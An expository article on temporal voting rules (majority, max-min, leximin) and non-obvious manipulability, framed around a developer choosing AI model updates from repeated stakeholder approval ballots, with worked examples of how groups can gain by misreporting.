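# Non-obvious manipulation and leximin selection in repeated feedback on AI model updates

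## Repeated choice of model updates as a voting problem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many participants' preferences into one decision. Temporal voting is the branch that studies a series of decisions, in which the same participants vote each time and one option wins each time. Outcomes are judged by how each participant fares over the whole series. A company faces this kind of problem when it keeps updating an AI model after release and asks outside parties about each update. It has several candidate updates but can ship only one, and the parties disagree about which.

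Suppose a developer plans four updates to a chatbot over a year. Each time there are three candidates: one makes the answers shorter, one makes them more detailed and one makes them more cautious. Associations of teachers, nurses and programmers report which candidates they would accept, and the developer picks one using a rule it announced beforehand. The nurses know the rule and their own preferences, but not what the others will report. It is hard to see how misreporting their preferences would help them if the developer simply counts approvals, but it might help if the rule favours whichever group has benefited least so far, because the nurses could then gain by appearing to have benefited less than they have.

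The two questions are whether a false report could ever help the nurses and whether they could tell that it would help without knowing the other reports. A rule is "not obviously manipulable" if they could not tell that a false report would help by considering only the best and worst that can happen to them. Answering either question requires an exact model.

### Groups, ballots and satisfaction

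A *group* is one participant whose feedback counts as one ballot. It may be a single annotator, a user or an organisation with a million members. In each *round*, the developer chooses exactly one candidate update. Every group submits an *approval ballot* in each round, which is the set of candidates it says it accepts. The set may contain one, several or all of the candidates.

The *satisfaction* of a group is the number of rounds in which the chosen update is one that the group approves. Write $o_t$ for the update chosen in round $t$ and $S_{i,t}$ for the set of candidates that group $i$ really accepts in that round. The group's *true satisfaction* is then

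$$u_i(o) = |\{t : o_t \in S_{i,t}\}|.$$

The developer cannot compute this number, because it has only the ballots $B_{i,t}$. It can compute the *recorded satisfaction*, which is the same count with $B_{i,t}$ in place of $S_{i,t}$. The two are equal for an honest group. When a group misreports, it changes its recorded satisfaction in the hope of raising its true satisfaction.

Researchers who study this voting model disagree about whether to allow blank ballots, in which a voter approves nothing. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) allow them in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. Borodin and Lueger (2026) don't allow them in *Online Temporal Voting*, reasoning that a voter who approves nothing is plausibly indifferent, just like one who approves everything. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) treat both cases in *Temporal Elections*, but they too think a voter with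 no particular opinion is better described as approving every option.

Under a simple count of approvals, a blank ballot and a full one have the same effect on the outcome, since a blank ballot adds nothing to any candidate and a full one adds one vote to each. The difference matters a lot if the developer prioritizes the worst-off group. If a group leaves three of its four ballots blank, its recorded satisfaction cannot exceed 1, and the developer can raise it above 0 only by choosing a candidate the group approves in the remaining round. If the group had instead approved every candidate in those three rounds, its satisfaction would already be 3, and the developer would have no special reason to favor it in the fourth. *Complete ballots* is the condition that every group approves at least one candidate in every round. Most of the later argument relies on the 2024 theorem of Elkind and colleagues,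 which requires this condition.

The model has two main versions, which differ in what the developer knows when it chooses. In the *offline* version, the developer has the ballots for every round before it makes its first choice, as when it polls its stakeholders once on a fixed roadmap. In the *online* version, it must settle each round before it knows the next round's ballots, as when it polls stakeholders about each release when the release is ready. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) also defines a semi-online case, in which the developer knows the number of rounds but learns the preferences one round at a time. The 2024 theorem concerns the offline version, where a group commits to all its ballots at once and the developer can trade off any round against any other.

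### Four ways to choose

Under *majority rule*, the developer chooses the candidate with the most approvals in each round, even if that candidate lacks a majority. Borodin and Lueger describe a circle of friends of whom a third always want the same pizza restaurant. The others hate pizza but cannot agree on an alternative, so everyone eats pizza every week. Majority rule does maximize total satisfaction, summed over all groups, and it is easy to compute because each round can be decided separately.

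A *max-min rule* is any rule that makes the lowest satisfaction of any group as high as possible. Under such a rule, the rounds can't be decided separately, because a group that loses in one round can be satisfied in another. This makes the calculation hard. Elkind and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete even to decide whether some sequence of choices gives every group one update it approves, and even when each ballot names exactly one candidate. (No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows.) If the series is short, the developer can check every possible sequence. For example, three candidates over four rounds make 81 sequences.

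Max-min usually leaves many sequences tied, so a usable rule needs a way to break ties. The *priority max-min rule* does this with a numbering of the groups fixed in advance. Among the sequences with the highest possible minimum, the developer keeps those that are best for group 1, then among these the ones that are best for group 2, and so on. Any sequences still tied after the last group give every group the same satisfaction, and the developer chooses between them using a fixed arbitrary order. This is the rule in the 2024 theorem.

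The *leximin rule* breaks ties without regard to the groups' names. For each sequence of updates, the groups' satisfactions are listed from lowest to highest. The rule ranks one sequence above another if it has the higher number at the first place where their lists differ. In effect, the developer raises the lowest satisfaction as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

The last two rules are easy to confuse, partly because of the wording in *Temporal Elections*. Its introduction refers to "leximin tie-breaking", but the formal definition, which the proof uses, goes through the agents in order of their index numbers. Both rules are max-min rules, and both guarantee that no other sequence would make one group better off without making another worse off, which max-min alone does not. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) note this for leximin in *Fair Public Decision Making*. The same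 reasoning covers the priority rule, because an improvement that made no group worse off would have won the tie-break. The two rules can otherwise differ widely.

### One hundred groups and four updates

An example from *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) shows the extent of this. Recast as a choice of model updates, it has 100 groups and four rounds, with the same three candidates, a, b and c, each time. In every round, 66 groups approve only a, 33 approve only b and one approves only c. The table gives each group's satisfaction, listed by the candidate it approves, and the total over all 100 groups.

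| Updates chosen (in any order) | Each a-group | Each b-group | The c-group | Total | Which rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 264 | majority |
| a, a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 166 | leximin |
| a, b, b, c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 133 | allowed by max-min |
| a, b, c, c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 | allowed by max-min |

Majority rule gives the 66 everything, and the other 34 groups go the whole year without a single update they wanted.

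To do better for the worst-off, the developer must choose each candidate at least once, which raises the lowest satisfaction to 1. It cannot reach 2, because three camps with no candidate in common would need six rounds. A max-min rule therefore fixes three of the four choices and leaves one free. Leximin uses the free round for a. The sorted list of satisfactions then has 34 ones followed by 66 twos, whereas an extra b would leave 67 ones and an extra c would leave 99. Max-min without a tie-break allows any of the three, so it admits 36 of the 81 possible sequences. In 12 of those, c is chosen twice, and the second choice benefits one group in a hundred. Lackner and colleagues call that outcome "rather questionable" and introduce leximin to remedy it.

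The priority max-min rule's result here depends on which group is numbered 1. If it is one of the 66, the result is the same as under leximin. If it is the lone c-group, the developer ships c twice.

The gap is even wider with only two rounds. Two updates cannot satisfy three camps, so the lowest satisfaction is always 0 and every sequence passes the max-min test. Leximin picks a and b, which leaves one group with nothing, whereas the priority rule with the c-group in first place picks c both times and leaves 99 groups with nothing. The priority rule can therefore be much less egalitarian than its family name suggests, and a theorem about it does not automatically apply to leximin.

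The example also shows how much each kind of rule depends on who gets a ballot. If the 66 like-minded groups merge into one organisation with one ballot, and the 33 do the same, majority rule results in a three-way tie in every round. A max-min rule still requires one a, one b and one c, but leximin no longer favours a for the fourth round.

### What the majority pays

Under leximin, each of the 66 groups drops from four approved updates to two, while 34 other groups go from none to one. The total falls 37%, from 264 to 166.

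A longer series makes this worse for the majority. Over twelve rounds, leximin would choose each candidate four times. The 66 groups would get their preferred candidate in a third of the rounds, as often as the single c-group, and the total would be 400, compared with 792 under majority rule. Leximin prioritizes the worst-off group and takes almost no account of how many groups share a preference.

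A milder promise can be much cheaper. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, studies several representation requirements. With complete ballots and at least as many rounds as groups, the weakest of them amounts to guaranteeing each group one approved update. For $n$ groups and $\ell$ rounds, the best total without this guarantee is at most

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell - n + 2\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

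times the best total with it. For 100 groups that factor is about 5.3 when there are 100 rounds, 1.7 when there are 200 and 1.1 when there are 1,000. So a floor of one approved update becomes almost free in the long run. Max-min keeps raising the floor as rounds are added, and the twelve-round case shows that this can stay expensive.

Much of the literature aims for something in between, where a group's influence is proportional to its size. Hazon and colleagues motivate their work with annotators who rank a language model's responses. Half of them consistently put the most concise response first, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Over six prompts, a proportional sequence would choose the concise response three times, the detailed one twice and the cautious one once. Leximin would choose each twice if each annotator accepts only their first choice. In the 100-group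 example, Lackner and colleagues also try Proportional Approval Voting, which scores a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the sequence with the highest sum. It chooses a three times and b once. The total is 231, much closer to the majority's best, but the c-group gets nothing.

One reason for a developer to accept the larger loss under a max-min rule is that it may encourage participation. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) argues that minorities have an incentive to take part if they get a fair amount of influence, and that decisions then rest on more representative preference data. This seems to matter for anyone who depends on feedback, since a group that has lost every round has little reason to fill in the next ballot carefully. Lackner also cautions that including everyone may not be beneficial in high-stakes political decisions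 where some voters hold extremist views that harm society. The same concern applies to model updates. If c in the example is a harmful update, any max-min rule will select it at least once in four rounds, because one group wants only c. The developer would have to keep such candidates off the ballot.

### From perpetual voting to temporal elections

Lackner introduced this approach to repeated votes in the 2020 paper, under the name *perpetual voting*. In the opening example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority wants French food every week, but a fair plan would send them to Indian restaurants about 40% of the time. Lackner's rules, which are online by construction, achieve this by taking earlier decisions into account, and most of them give more weight to voters who have lost before.

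Conitzer and colleagues had already studied a similar problem, in which players decide several public issues at the same time and each player assigns a numerical value to every alternative. Leximin was one of the mechanisms they compared. Elkind and colleagues' *temporal elections* use yes-or-no ballots, as in Lackner's model, and decide all rounds together, as in Conitzer's.

Borodin and Lueger say that "perpetual" and "temporal" voting describe essentially the same framework, but Teh distinguishes them because in perpetual voting each decision depends explicitly on the history of past rounds. Teh's distinction is more useful for questions about honest reporting. Both settings use the same ballots and measure satisfaction the same way, but a result that holds when the developer has every ballot in advance need not hold for a rule such as *sequential leximin*, which in each round picks the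 option with the best leximin result so far, without looking ahead.

Some newer work applies the framework directly to AI. Chandak and colleagues used a large set of people's answers to ethical dilemmas to train a separate preference model for each country, then had each model vote as its country's representative. Unless the countries' preferences were already very similar, proportional voting rules spread satisfaction more equally than a single model trained on answers from all the countries.

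### Yes-or-no approval and equal rounds

The model is simple because it makes some strong assumptions. The first is that a group either accepts an update or doesn't. An annotator who likes a slightly more than b, and both far more than c, has to choose a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable updates. Lackner and colleagues call this a natural starting point and leave finer preferences to future work.

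Richer ballots create other difficulties. Hazon and colleagues let voters rank the candidates, but must then consider how far down each ranking the acceptable ones go, which may differ between voters and between rounds. *The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023) uses numerical values and notes that leximin is sensitive to their units. A group that scores updates out of 10 will look far worse off than a group with identical opinions that scores them out of 100, so the developer must first put the scores on a common scale. Approval ballots avoid this problem because every update a voter accepts adds exactly 1, whoever the voter is.

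The second assumption is that all rounds matter equally, so an update that changes how a chatbot greets people counts as much as one that changes its medical answers. The survey *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, by Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, lists rounds of differing importance among the open research directions. Lackner suggested that voters who care less about an issue could give way to those for whom it is critical, and get higher priority in later decisions.

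The count also assumes that rounds are independent, so what a group wants in round three does not depend on what the developer shipped in round two. Chandak and colleagues concede that many applications don't fit this assumption exactly. Updates to one model probably fit it less well than dinners do, because each update builds on the last.

Finally, the same groups take part in every round. Lackner left open how to treat voters who skip rounds or join late. This matters for a rule that protects the worst-off, because a group that joins in round ten with a recorded satisfaction of 0 would immediately get the highest priority.

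## What makes a manipulation obvious

A rule is *strategyproof* if no group can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority rule is strategyproof when groups cast approval ballots. Approving an update the nurses dislike can only help it win, and withholding approval from one they like can only help it lose. An honest ballot is therefore at least as good for them as any other, so they don't need to guess what the teachers and programmers will do.

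Few voting rules are strategyproof. The best-known result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) states it for rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each wins under some set of rankings, and voters may rank them in any order. Then the rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning one particular voter's favourite always wins.

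The theorem doesn't rule out majority rule on approval ballots, because it assumes that voters might hold any ranking. A group in the developer's model only sorts each round's updates into those it accepts and those it doesn't. But approval ballots don't guarantee strategyproofness, since the max-min rules use them too and are not strategyproof.

One response is to require something weaker than strategyproofness. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, points out that a rule fails strategyproofness if one lie is profitable in one situation, even if the same lie would hurt the liar in others. Someone who doesn't know which situation they are in may have no reason to tell such a lie.

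### Best cases and worst cases

In *Obvious manipulations*, Troyan and Morrill (2020) proposed the weaker standard that Elkind and colleagues use in their 2024 theorem. A participant compares the worst outcome she could get by lying with the worst she could get by being honest, then compares the best outcomes in the same way. A lie is an obvious manipulation if it gives the better outcome in either comparison. A rule that allows no obvious manipulations is *not obviously manipulable*, or NOM.

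In the notation of the model, let $f$ be the rule, $S_i$ the honest ballots of group $i$ for all rounds, $B_i$ any false ones and $B_{-i}$ the ballots of everyone else. The rule is NOM if, for every group and every choice of $S_i$ and $B_i$,

$$\min_{B_{-i}} u_i\big(f(S_i, B_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \min_{B_{-i}} u_i\big(f(B_i, B_{-i})\big)$$

$$\max_{B_{-i}} u_i\big(f(S_i, B_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \max_{B_{-i}} u_i\big(f(B_i, B_{-i})\big)$$

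The minimum and maximum range over everything the other groups might report. In words, lying cannot raise a group's worst case or its best case. Both sides use true satisfaction, because a group that lies still cares about the updates it really likes.

Every strategyproof rule is NOM. If a lie never beats honesty against any particular set of reports, it can't beat honesty at the extremes.

Troyan and Morrill justify comparing extremes by proving that a profitable lie is obvious if and only if a participant who cannot reason case by case can identify it as profitable. Such a participant knows which outcomes each of her possible reports can lead to, but not how those outcomes depend on what the others report. Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, repeats their example of a neighbourhood parent group that doesn't understand how the school-assignment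 algorithm works but has kept track of what families submitted and where their children ended up.

Suppose honesty can yield anything from 0 to 3, and a lie can yield as much as 4. Whenever the lie yields 4, honesty would have yielded at most 3, so the lie does better in at least one situation. The same reasoning applies to the worst case, because if honesty can yield 0 and the lie always yields at least 1, the lie does better whenever honesty would yield 0.

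Now suppose that neither the best case nor the worst case is better under the lie than under honesty. Then the participant can't be sure that lying would ever help, because everything she knows is consistent with a rule under which it never does. The lie's good outcomes might occur only where honesty gives its best outcome, and honesty's bad outcomes might occur only where the lie gives its worst.

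Even when a manipulation is obvious, an agent learns only that it benefits her in at least one situation. She doesn't learn how likely that situation is, or how much the lie would harm her in the others.

### Schools, auctions and elections

Under the Boston mechanism, a common way of assigning children to public schools, each school first fills its seats with children who ranked it first and only then considers those who ranked it second. A family might prefer school A to B and B to C, and have high enough priority at B to be certain of a seat if it ranks B first. If it honestly ranks A first, it may be rejected by A and find B already full, which leaves C. Ranking B first guarantees B, so the lie is an obvious manipulation because it raises the family's worst case from C to B.

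In pay-as-bid auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, the manipulation is obvious from the best case instead. A bidder who values a painting at $100 and bids $100 gains nothing whether she wins or loses. If she bids $60, she might win and gain $40.

Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously manipulable. A matching is stable if no child prefers, to their own school, one that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The standard way to find a stable matching is deferred acceptance, in which children apply in order of preference and schools hold them provisionally, dropping them if someone with higher priority applies later. Ranking A first therefore doesn't hurt the child's chances at B, and the mechanism is strategyproof for families. In the version where schools make the offers, families can sometimes gain by lying, but Troyan and Morrill showed that they never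 have an obvious way to do so.

Troyan's own paper adds the rank-minimizing mechanism. This is closer in spirit to a max-min rule because it optimizes a single measure over all possible assignments. It picks the assignment with the lowest average rank, where a child who gets their first choice counts as 1, their second choice as 2 and so on. An earlier result by Clayton Featherstone shows that no mechanism that optimizes in this way can be strategyproof.

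Troyan proves that the rank-minimizing mechanism is not obviously manipulable (NOM) by considering what happens when every other family submits the same ranking as one honest family. Suppose this family's four favourite schools can't hold all the children, but its five favourites can. Those five schools then take all the children, and the family may get its fifth choice. An honest family can't do worse than that, whatever the others report. If it got its sixth choice, one of its top five schools would have a free seat, and moving the child there would lower the average rank.

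Now suppose the family lies and the others submit the same false ranking. The family's four real favourites don't have room for all the children, so some child ends up at the family's fifth choice or worse. Since all the submitted rankings are identical, it could be this family's child. Lying therefore cannot improve the worst case. It cannot improve the best case either, because an honest family can already get its first choice.

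Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, applied the test to elections with at least three voters and three candidates. Most familiar rules passed, including plurality rule (one vote each, most votes wins), the Borda count and every rule that always elects a candidate who beats each of the others head to head. Many of these rules pass because they always elect a candidate who is the favourite of all but one voter. Under such a rule, no voter can exclude any candidate on her own, so all her reports have the same best case and the same worst case.

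The rules pass because one ballot has so little power over the range of outcomes, so passing is no evidence that honesty is a good policy. Aziz and Lam observe that plurality passes, although people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. Voters manipulate it, for example, when they abandon a favorite who can't win and vote for the better of the two leading candidates.

A rule that can fail is k-approval, in which each voter must approve exactly $k$ of the $m$ candidates. Aziz and Lam proved that with $n$ voters it is obviously manipulable if and only if

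$$n \le \frac{m-2}{m-k}.$$

Suppose three voters each approve six of eight candidates for a prize, with ties going to the oldest. Each voter in effect strikes out two names, so at least two candidates have everyone's approval. One voter's sixth favourite is the oldest candidate, and the two she likes least are the youngest. If she honestly strikes out her bottom two, the oldest may survive and win, so her worst case is her sixth choice. If she instead strikes out the oldest and her least favourite, her seventh choice may survive but will lose the tie-break to any other survivor, so her worst case is her fifth choice. With a fourth voter, the obvious manipulation disappears, because four voters can strike out all eight names between them.

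The developer's approval ballots work differently because a group may approve any number of updates. But the example still suggests that small panels with many options deserve more suspicion than large electorates.

NOM can also be hard to satisfy. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, studied how to divide a fixed quantity among people who each have an ideal amount. With two people, if each person's share depends on their own preferences only through their ideal amount, any efficient NOM rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets their ideal amount.

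### Obvious strategyproofness and safe manipulation

Because of its name, NOM is easy to confuse with *obvious strategyproofness*, a much stricter standard that *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced three years earlier. Obvious strategyproofness requires that, from the earliest point where honest play and a deviation differ, the worst outcome from honest play is at least as good as the best outcome from the deviation.

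In Li's main example, an object is worth $10 to a bidder. In an ascending auction, while the price is below $10, quitting gains her nothing, and staying in until $10 can't leave her with less. Above $10, she can't gain by staying in, so the right choice is plain at every step. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding $10 is also the best strategy, but this is harder to see because a bid of $11 might win the object for $8, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $11 is no improvement, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible highest rival bid. Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. The mechanisms in each pair implemented the same rule, but only one was obviously strategyproof. Subjects played the best strategy significantly more often in that one, even after five rounds with feedback.

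Obvious strategyproofness implies strategyproofness, which in turn implies NOM. The same limited participant helps to explain the strongest and weakest of these conditions. She can tell that honesty is best under an obviously strategyproof mechanism, whereas under a NOM mechanism she merely can't tell that any lie would benefit her. Majority rule on approval ballots is strategyproof but not obviously so. If the nurses lie, all four updates may still suit them, and if they are honest, perhaps none will, so the ranges of possible outcomes alone don't show them that honesty is best.

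A lie is a *safe manipulation* if, given what the liar knows about the other reports, it never leaves her worse off than honesty would and sometimes leaves her better off. Yoshimura assesses rules by how many other people's reports someone must know before she can manipulate safely, a measure Hartman and colleagues introduced in 2025.

A rule can be NOM and still do badly on this measure. Suppose the developer keeps the current model unless all three associations name the same update. The nurses prefer the cautious update, then the detailed one, then no change. Arribillaga and Bonifacio use a rule of this type as an example of NOM. An honest report gives the nurses the cautious update at best and no change at worst, and no false report improves either case. But Yoshimura shows that knowing one other ballot can be enough to make a false report worthwhile. If the nurses learn that the programmers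 have named the detailed update, they know that the cautious one cannot win. If they name the detailed one too, they get it when the teachers also name it and are no worse off otherwise.

These definitions all concern one group acting alone. Coalitions need separate definitions, and so do rules that settle each round's outcome before the next round.

### A harmless lie that NOM overlooks

NOM's main weakness is that it depends only on the best and worst cases, not on anything between them. Suppose the other associations can report in only three ways, and the nurses' true satisfaction in each case is as follows.

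| The nurses' report | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lie A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lie B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lie A never hurts the nurses, so it is safe even if they know nothing about the other ballots, and in case 2 it gets them two more updates that they like. Under NOM, it is still not obvious, because its best and worst cases are the same as those of honesty. Lie B is obvious because it raises the worst case from 0 to 1, but if the three cases are equally likely, it gets the nurses an average of only 1 update that they like, compared with 1.33 for honesty and 2 for Lie A.

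The table shows that NOM isn't always a stronger requirement than immunity to lies like A when voters have no information, although Aziz and Lam remark that it is.

Troyan defends NOM on the grounds that best and worst cases are likely to be particularly salient, and that the standard makes no assumptions about what participants believe. Under other relaxations of strategyproofness, honesty need only benefit participants on average, which depends on how likely each set of reports is. Aziz and Lam add that voters often can't see each other's ballots, which makes it hard to work out a useful lie.

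This seems persuasive for a parent with many past results, but less so for a group that knows the rule. Hidden ballots don't protect against Lie A, because it is at least as good as honesty whatever those ballots contain. The nurses can find it just by going through the cases. With complete ballots and three candidates, an association can approve seven sets of updates in each round, which makes 2,401 possible reports over four rounds. The other two associations can therefore report in about 5.8 million ways, and an ordinary computer could compare a given lie with honesty in all of them. NOM relies mainly on participants being unable or unwilling to do this.

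### What people do in experiments

Most of the evidence comes from school choice. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that earlier experiments consistently found much more manipulation under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) makes the stronger claim that NOM accurately predicts how much people manipulate different mechanisms in school choice and auctions. But the comparison with Boston can't show that NOM explains the difference, because deferred acceptance is also strategyproof.

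Comparing a strategyproof mechanism with one that is only NOM is more informative. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) did this in *School Choice with Consent*. Their 500 participants competed in groups of five for five school places over 20 periods, with complete information about each other's preferences. The study compared deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, with an efficiency-adjusted version that is only NOM. The adjusted version lets students waive priorities that don't help them but hurt other students. Participants told the truth 67% of the time under this version and 44% under ordinary deferred acceptance. Truth-telling was more common under the adjusted version both in markets where lying could help and in one where it couldn't. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people tell the truth because the adjusted mechanism is so hard to game.

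Freer and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 324 parents. In each market, 18 people competed for 18 seats at seven schools, and those who got their first choice received £55. Parents knew how many others had priority over them at each school and how many had it as their top choice, but they didn't know anyone else's full preferences. They ranked the schools once, under one of three mechanisms.

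| Mechanism | Standard it meets | Truthful | Gained by lying | Lost by lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | strategyproof | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | NOM | 29% | 0% | 27% |
| Rank-minimizing | NOM | 23% | 6% | 41% |

The differences in truthfulness are not statistically significant. About 88% of the parents passed a quiz on how their mechanism worked. Profitable lies existed under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, but nobody found one. Parents and students with higher scores on a reasoning test were less likely to be truthful.

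These results support the narrow claim behind NOM, that people have trouble finding lies that benefit them, but they are evidence against the hope that people will therefore be honest. This matters to a developer because a rule that optimizes over ballots will also optimize over false ones. With honest rankings, the rank-minimizing mechanism would have given these parents an average rank of 1.66, but with the rankings they submitted, the average was 2.35. Under deferred acceptance, the average rose only from 2.72 to 2.84, since most lies had no effect.

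People seem to lie more when they know more about each other's preferences. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) describes experiments on dividing a resource whose parts are worth different amounts to different people. Subjects misreported even in the first round, before they knew anything about their opponents' preferences. In a two-person procedure they averaged 68 points, when they would have earned 60 by being honest, but in a four-person one they averaged 23, which was 7 fewer than they could have guaranteed themselves by being honest. Truth-telling then declined as they learned what their opponents wanted. When the experimenters told them their opponents' preferences, over 55% successfully manipulated a procedure that the researchers had expected to be too complicated to manipulate.

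## Why max-min selection rewards misreporting

Under a max-min rule, a group can gain in a round it cares about by appearing to have lost in another. Majority rule doesn't allow this, because a ballot in one round has no effect on other rounds. Elkind and colleagues prove that no deterministic max-min rule, meaning one that always makes the same choices from the same ballots, is strategyproof. If groups may cast blank ballots, every such rule fails even the weaker NOM standard.

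### The proof for majority rule

Suppose the developer breaks ties using a fixed order of the candidates. The choice in each round then depends only on that round's ballots, so it is enough to show that the nurses can't gain within a single round.

Let p be the update that wins when the nurses are honest. If they like p, they can't do better in that round. If they don't, every update q they like has lost to p, either because q had fewer approvals or because it tied with p and comes later in the tie-breaking order.

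The nurses already approve q and don't approve p, so a false ballot can only lower q's count or raise p's, and q still loses. A false ballot could make a third update win, but only one that the nurses don't like either.

This argument works with or without blank ballots, but it needs a tie-breaking order that ignores the other rounds. If the developer broke ties in favour of whichever group had won least so far, the rounds would no longer be separate, and the nurses might have a reason to misreport in early rounds so that they appeared to have lost.

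### Hiding approval for a popular update

The counterexample for max-min rules, Proposition 4.2 in *Temporal Elections*, has three groups (teachers, nurses and programmers) and two rounds. In round one, all three groups accept only candidate a, which fixes a fault that annoys everybody. In round two, the teachers accept only a, the nurses only b and the programmers only c.

If everyone is honest, the developer must ship a in round one, because any other choice would please nobody and round two can please only one group. After that, every group has a satisfaction of 1, and no choice in round two can raise all three to 2, so the second round is a tie. Suppose the tie-break picks a again, so that the nurses finish with 1.

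Suppose the nurses claim to accept only c in round one and report honestly in round two. The table gives the recorded satisfaction of the teachers, nurses and programmers, in that order.

| Updates chosen | All honest | Lowest | Nurses lie | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 |
| a, then b | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| a, then c | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0 |
| b or c, then anything | at least two groups at 0 | 0 | at least one group at 0 | 0 |

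Only one sequence now leaves no group at 0, so every max-min rule must choose it. The nurses get both the fix, which they wanted all along, and b, so their true satisfaction rises from 1 to 2.

A different tie-break wouldn't remove the incentive to lie. When everyone is honest, at least two of the three groups finish with a satisfaction of 1, whatever the developer ships in round two, and any of them could have told the same lie. Drawing lots wouldn't help either, because at most one group can be certain of winning the draw, while the lie makes a satisfaction of 2 certain. Requiring complete ballots wouldn't help because every ballot in the example already names a candidate. Elkind and colleagues use a fourth candidate as the decoy, but c works equally well.

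The example depends on the third group. With only the teachers and the nurses, the developer could ship c first and a second. Each group would then have one approved update according to the ballots, but the nurses would actually have none. With three groups, both of the others need a in round one, so the developer cannot satisfy the false ballot. This is the simplest case of *free-riding*, in which a group withholds approval from an update it likes because the update will win anyway.

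The damage in this example is modest. One group was always going to get two updates and the others one each, and the lie only changes which group gets two. But the developer's records now show all three groups at 1, which looks equal.

### A blank ballot that cannot lose

The nurses needed to know a lot about the other ballots to be sure their lie would work. If the developer allows blank ballots, a different lie requires no such knowledge.

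Suppose two groups, nurses and teachers, vote on candidates a and b in each of two rounds. The nurses would be happy with either candidate in round one but accept only a in round two. They don't know the teachers' ballots.

One possible set of ballots matters more than the rest. Suppose both groups leave round one blank, and in round two the nurses approve only a and the teachers only b. One group must finish with 0, so the outcome depends on how the rule breaks ties. Say it favours the nurses. (If it favours the teachers, the same argument works with the groups swapped.)

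Honest nurses approve both candidates in round one, so their recorded satisfaction is at least 1 before round two. If the teachers leave round one blank and approve only b in round two, the developer can give both groups a satisfaction of at least 1 only by choosing b. The nurses then finish with 1, which is their worst case because they like whatever wins round one.

Suppose instead that the nurses feign dislike of both candidates in round one by leaving it blank. On paper, they can now get above 0 only if a wins round two. The teachers' ballots fall into three cases:

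- The teachers approve something in round one. The developer can satisfy them there and satisfy the nurses with a in round two.
- The teachers leave round one blank but approve a in round two, with or without b. Choosing a satisfies both groups.
- The teachers leave round one blank and approve only b in round two. This is the tie, and the rule favours the nurses.

So a wins round two in every case. The nurses also actually like whichever option wins round one, so they are certain to get 2. The lie raises their worst case from 1 to 2, which makes it an obvious manipulation. It is also safe, because nobody can get more than 2 from two rounds.

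Here the nurses would have found the lie under any reasonable standard. Finding it doesn't require them to guess what the teachers will do, and it doesn't depend on a technicality in how NOM treats best and worst cases.

The proof also assumes that each group approves something in at least one round. Elkind and colleagues delete any group that doesn't, since no choice could satisfy it. If the teachers could leave both rounds blank, the lowest satisfaction would be 0 whatever was chosen, so a bare max-min rule might arbitrarily choose b in round two. Leximin and the priority max-min rule don't need the assumption, because both would still choose a to raise the nurses' satisfaction from 0 to 1.

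The result therefore covers every deterministic max-min rule, including leximin. Settling the tie with a coin toss would only weaken the result, because the lying nurses would average 1.5 in their worst case, which is still better than 1. Under the priority max-min rule, the group that can use this lie is the one the developer has numbered 1, which already won every tie.

Elkind and colleagues note that maximizing the product of the groups' satisfactions, a compromise between majority rule and max-min, is also obviously manipulable when groups may cast blank ballots. With complete ballots, it still isn't strategyproof.

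### What a blank ballot means

The nurses' lie works because the developer reads a blank as "nothing pleases me", when their real view of round one is "anything will do". If the developer instead counted every blank as full approval, the nurses' blank would be identical to their honest ballot and gain them nothing. To look dissatisfied, they would have to approve only one of the two candidates, such as a, and that candidate could win. If the teachers also approve a in round one and only b in round two, the developer can ship a first, count both groups as satisfied, and then ship b. The nurses can avoid this risk only when a blank is read as dislike, because then no winner can count as a success for them. According to the 2024 theorem, complete ballots remove every obvious lie under the priority max-min rule.

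Counting blank ballots as full approval does not prevent the lie in the bug fix case, where the nurses approved c in round one and nobody's ballot was blank.

The policy also penalizes groups that truly dislike every candidate. If the programmers object to all the candidates in the first three rounds and say so by leaving their ballots blank, they will enter the fourth with a recorded satisfaction of 3 but a true satisfaction of 0, and the developer will give them the lowest priority. They would do better to approve whichever candidate seemed least likely to win, so the policy gives them a reason to misreport even though it stops the nurses from doing so.

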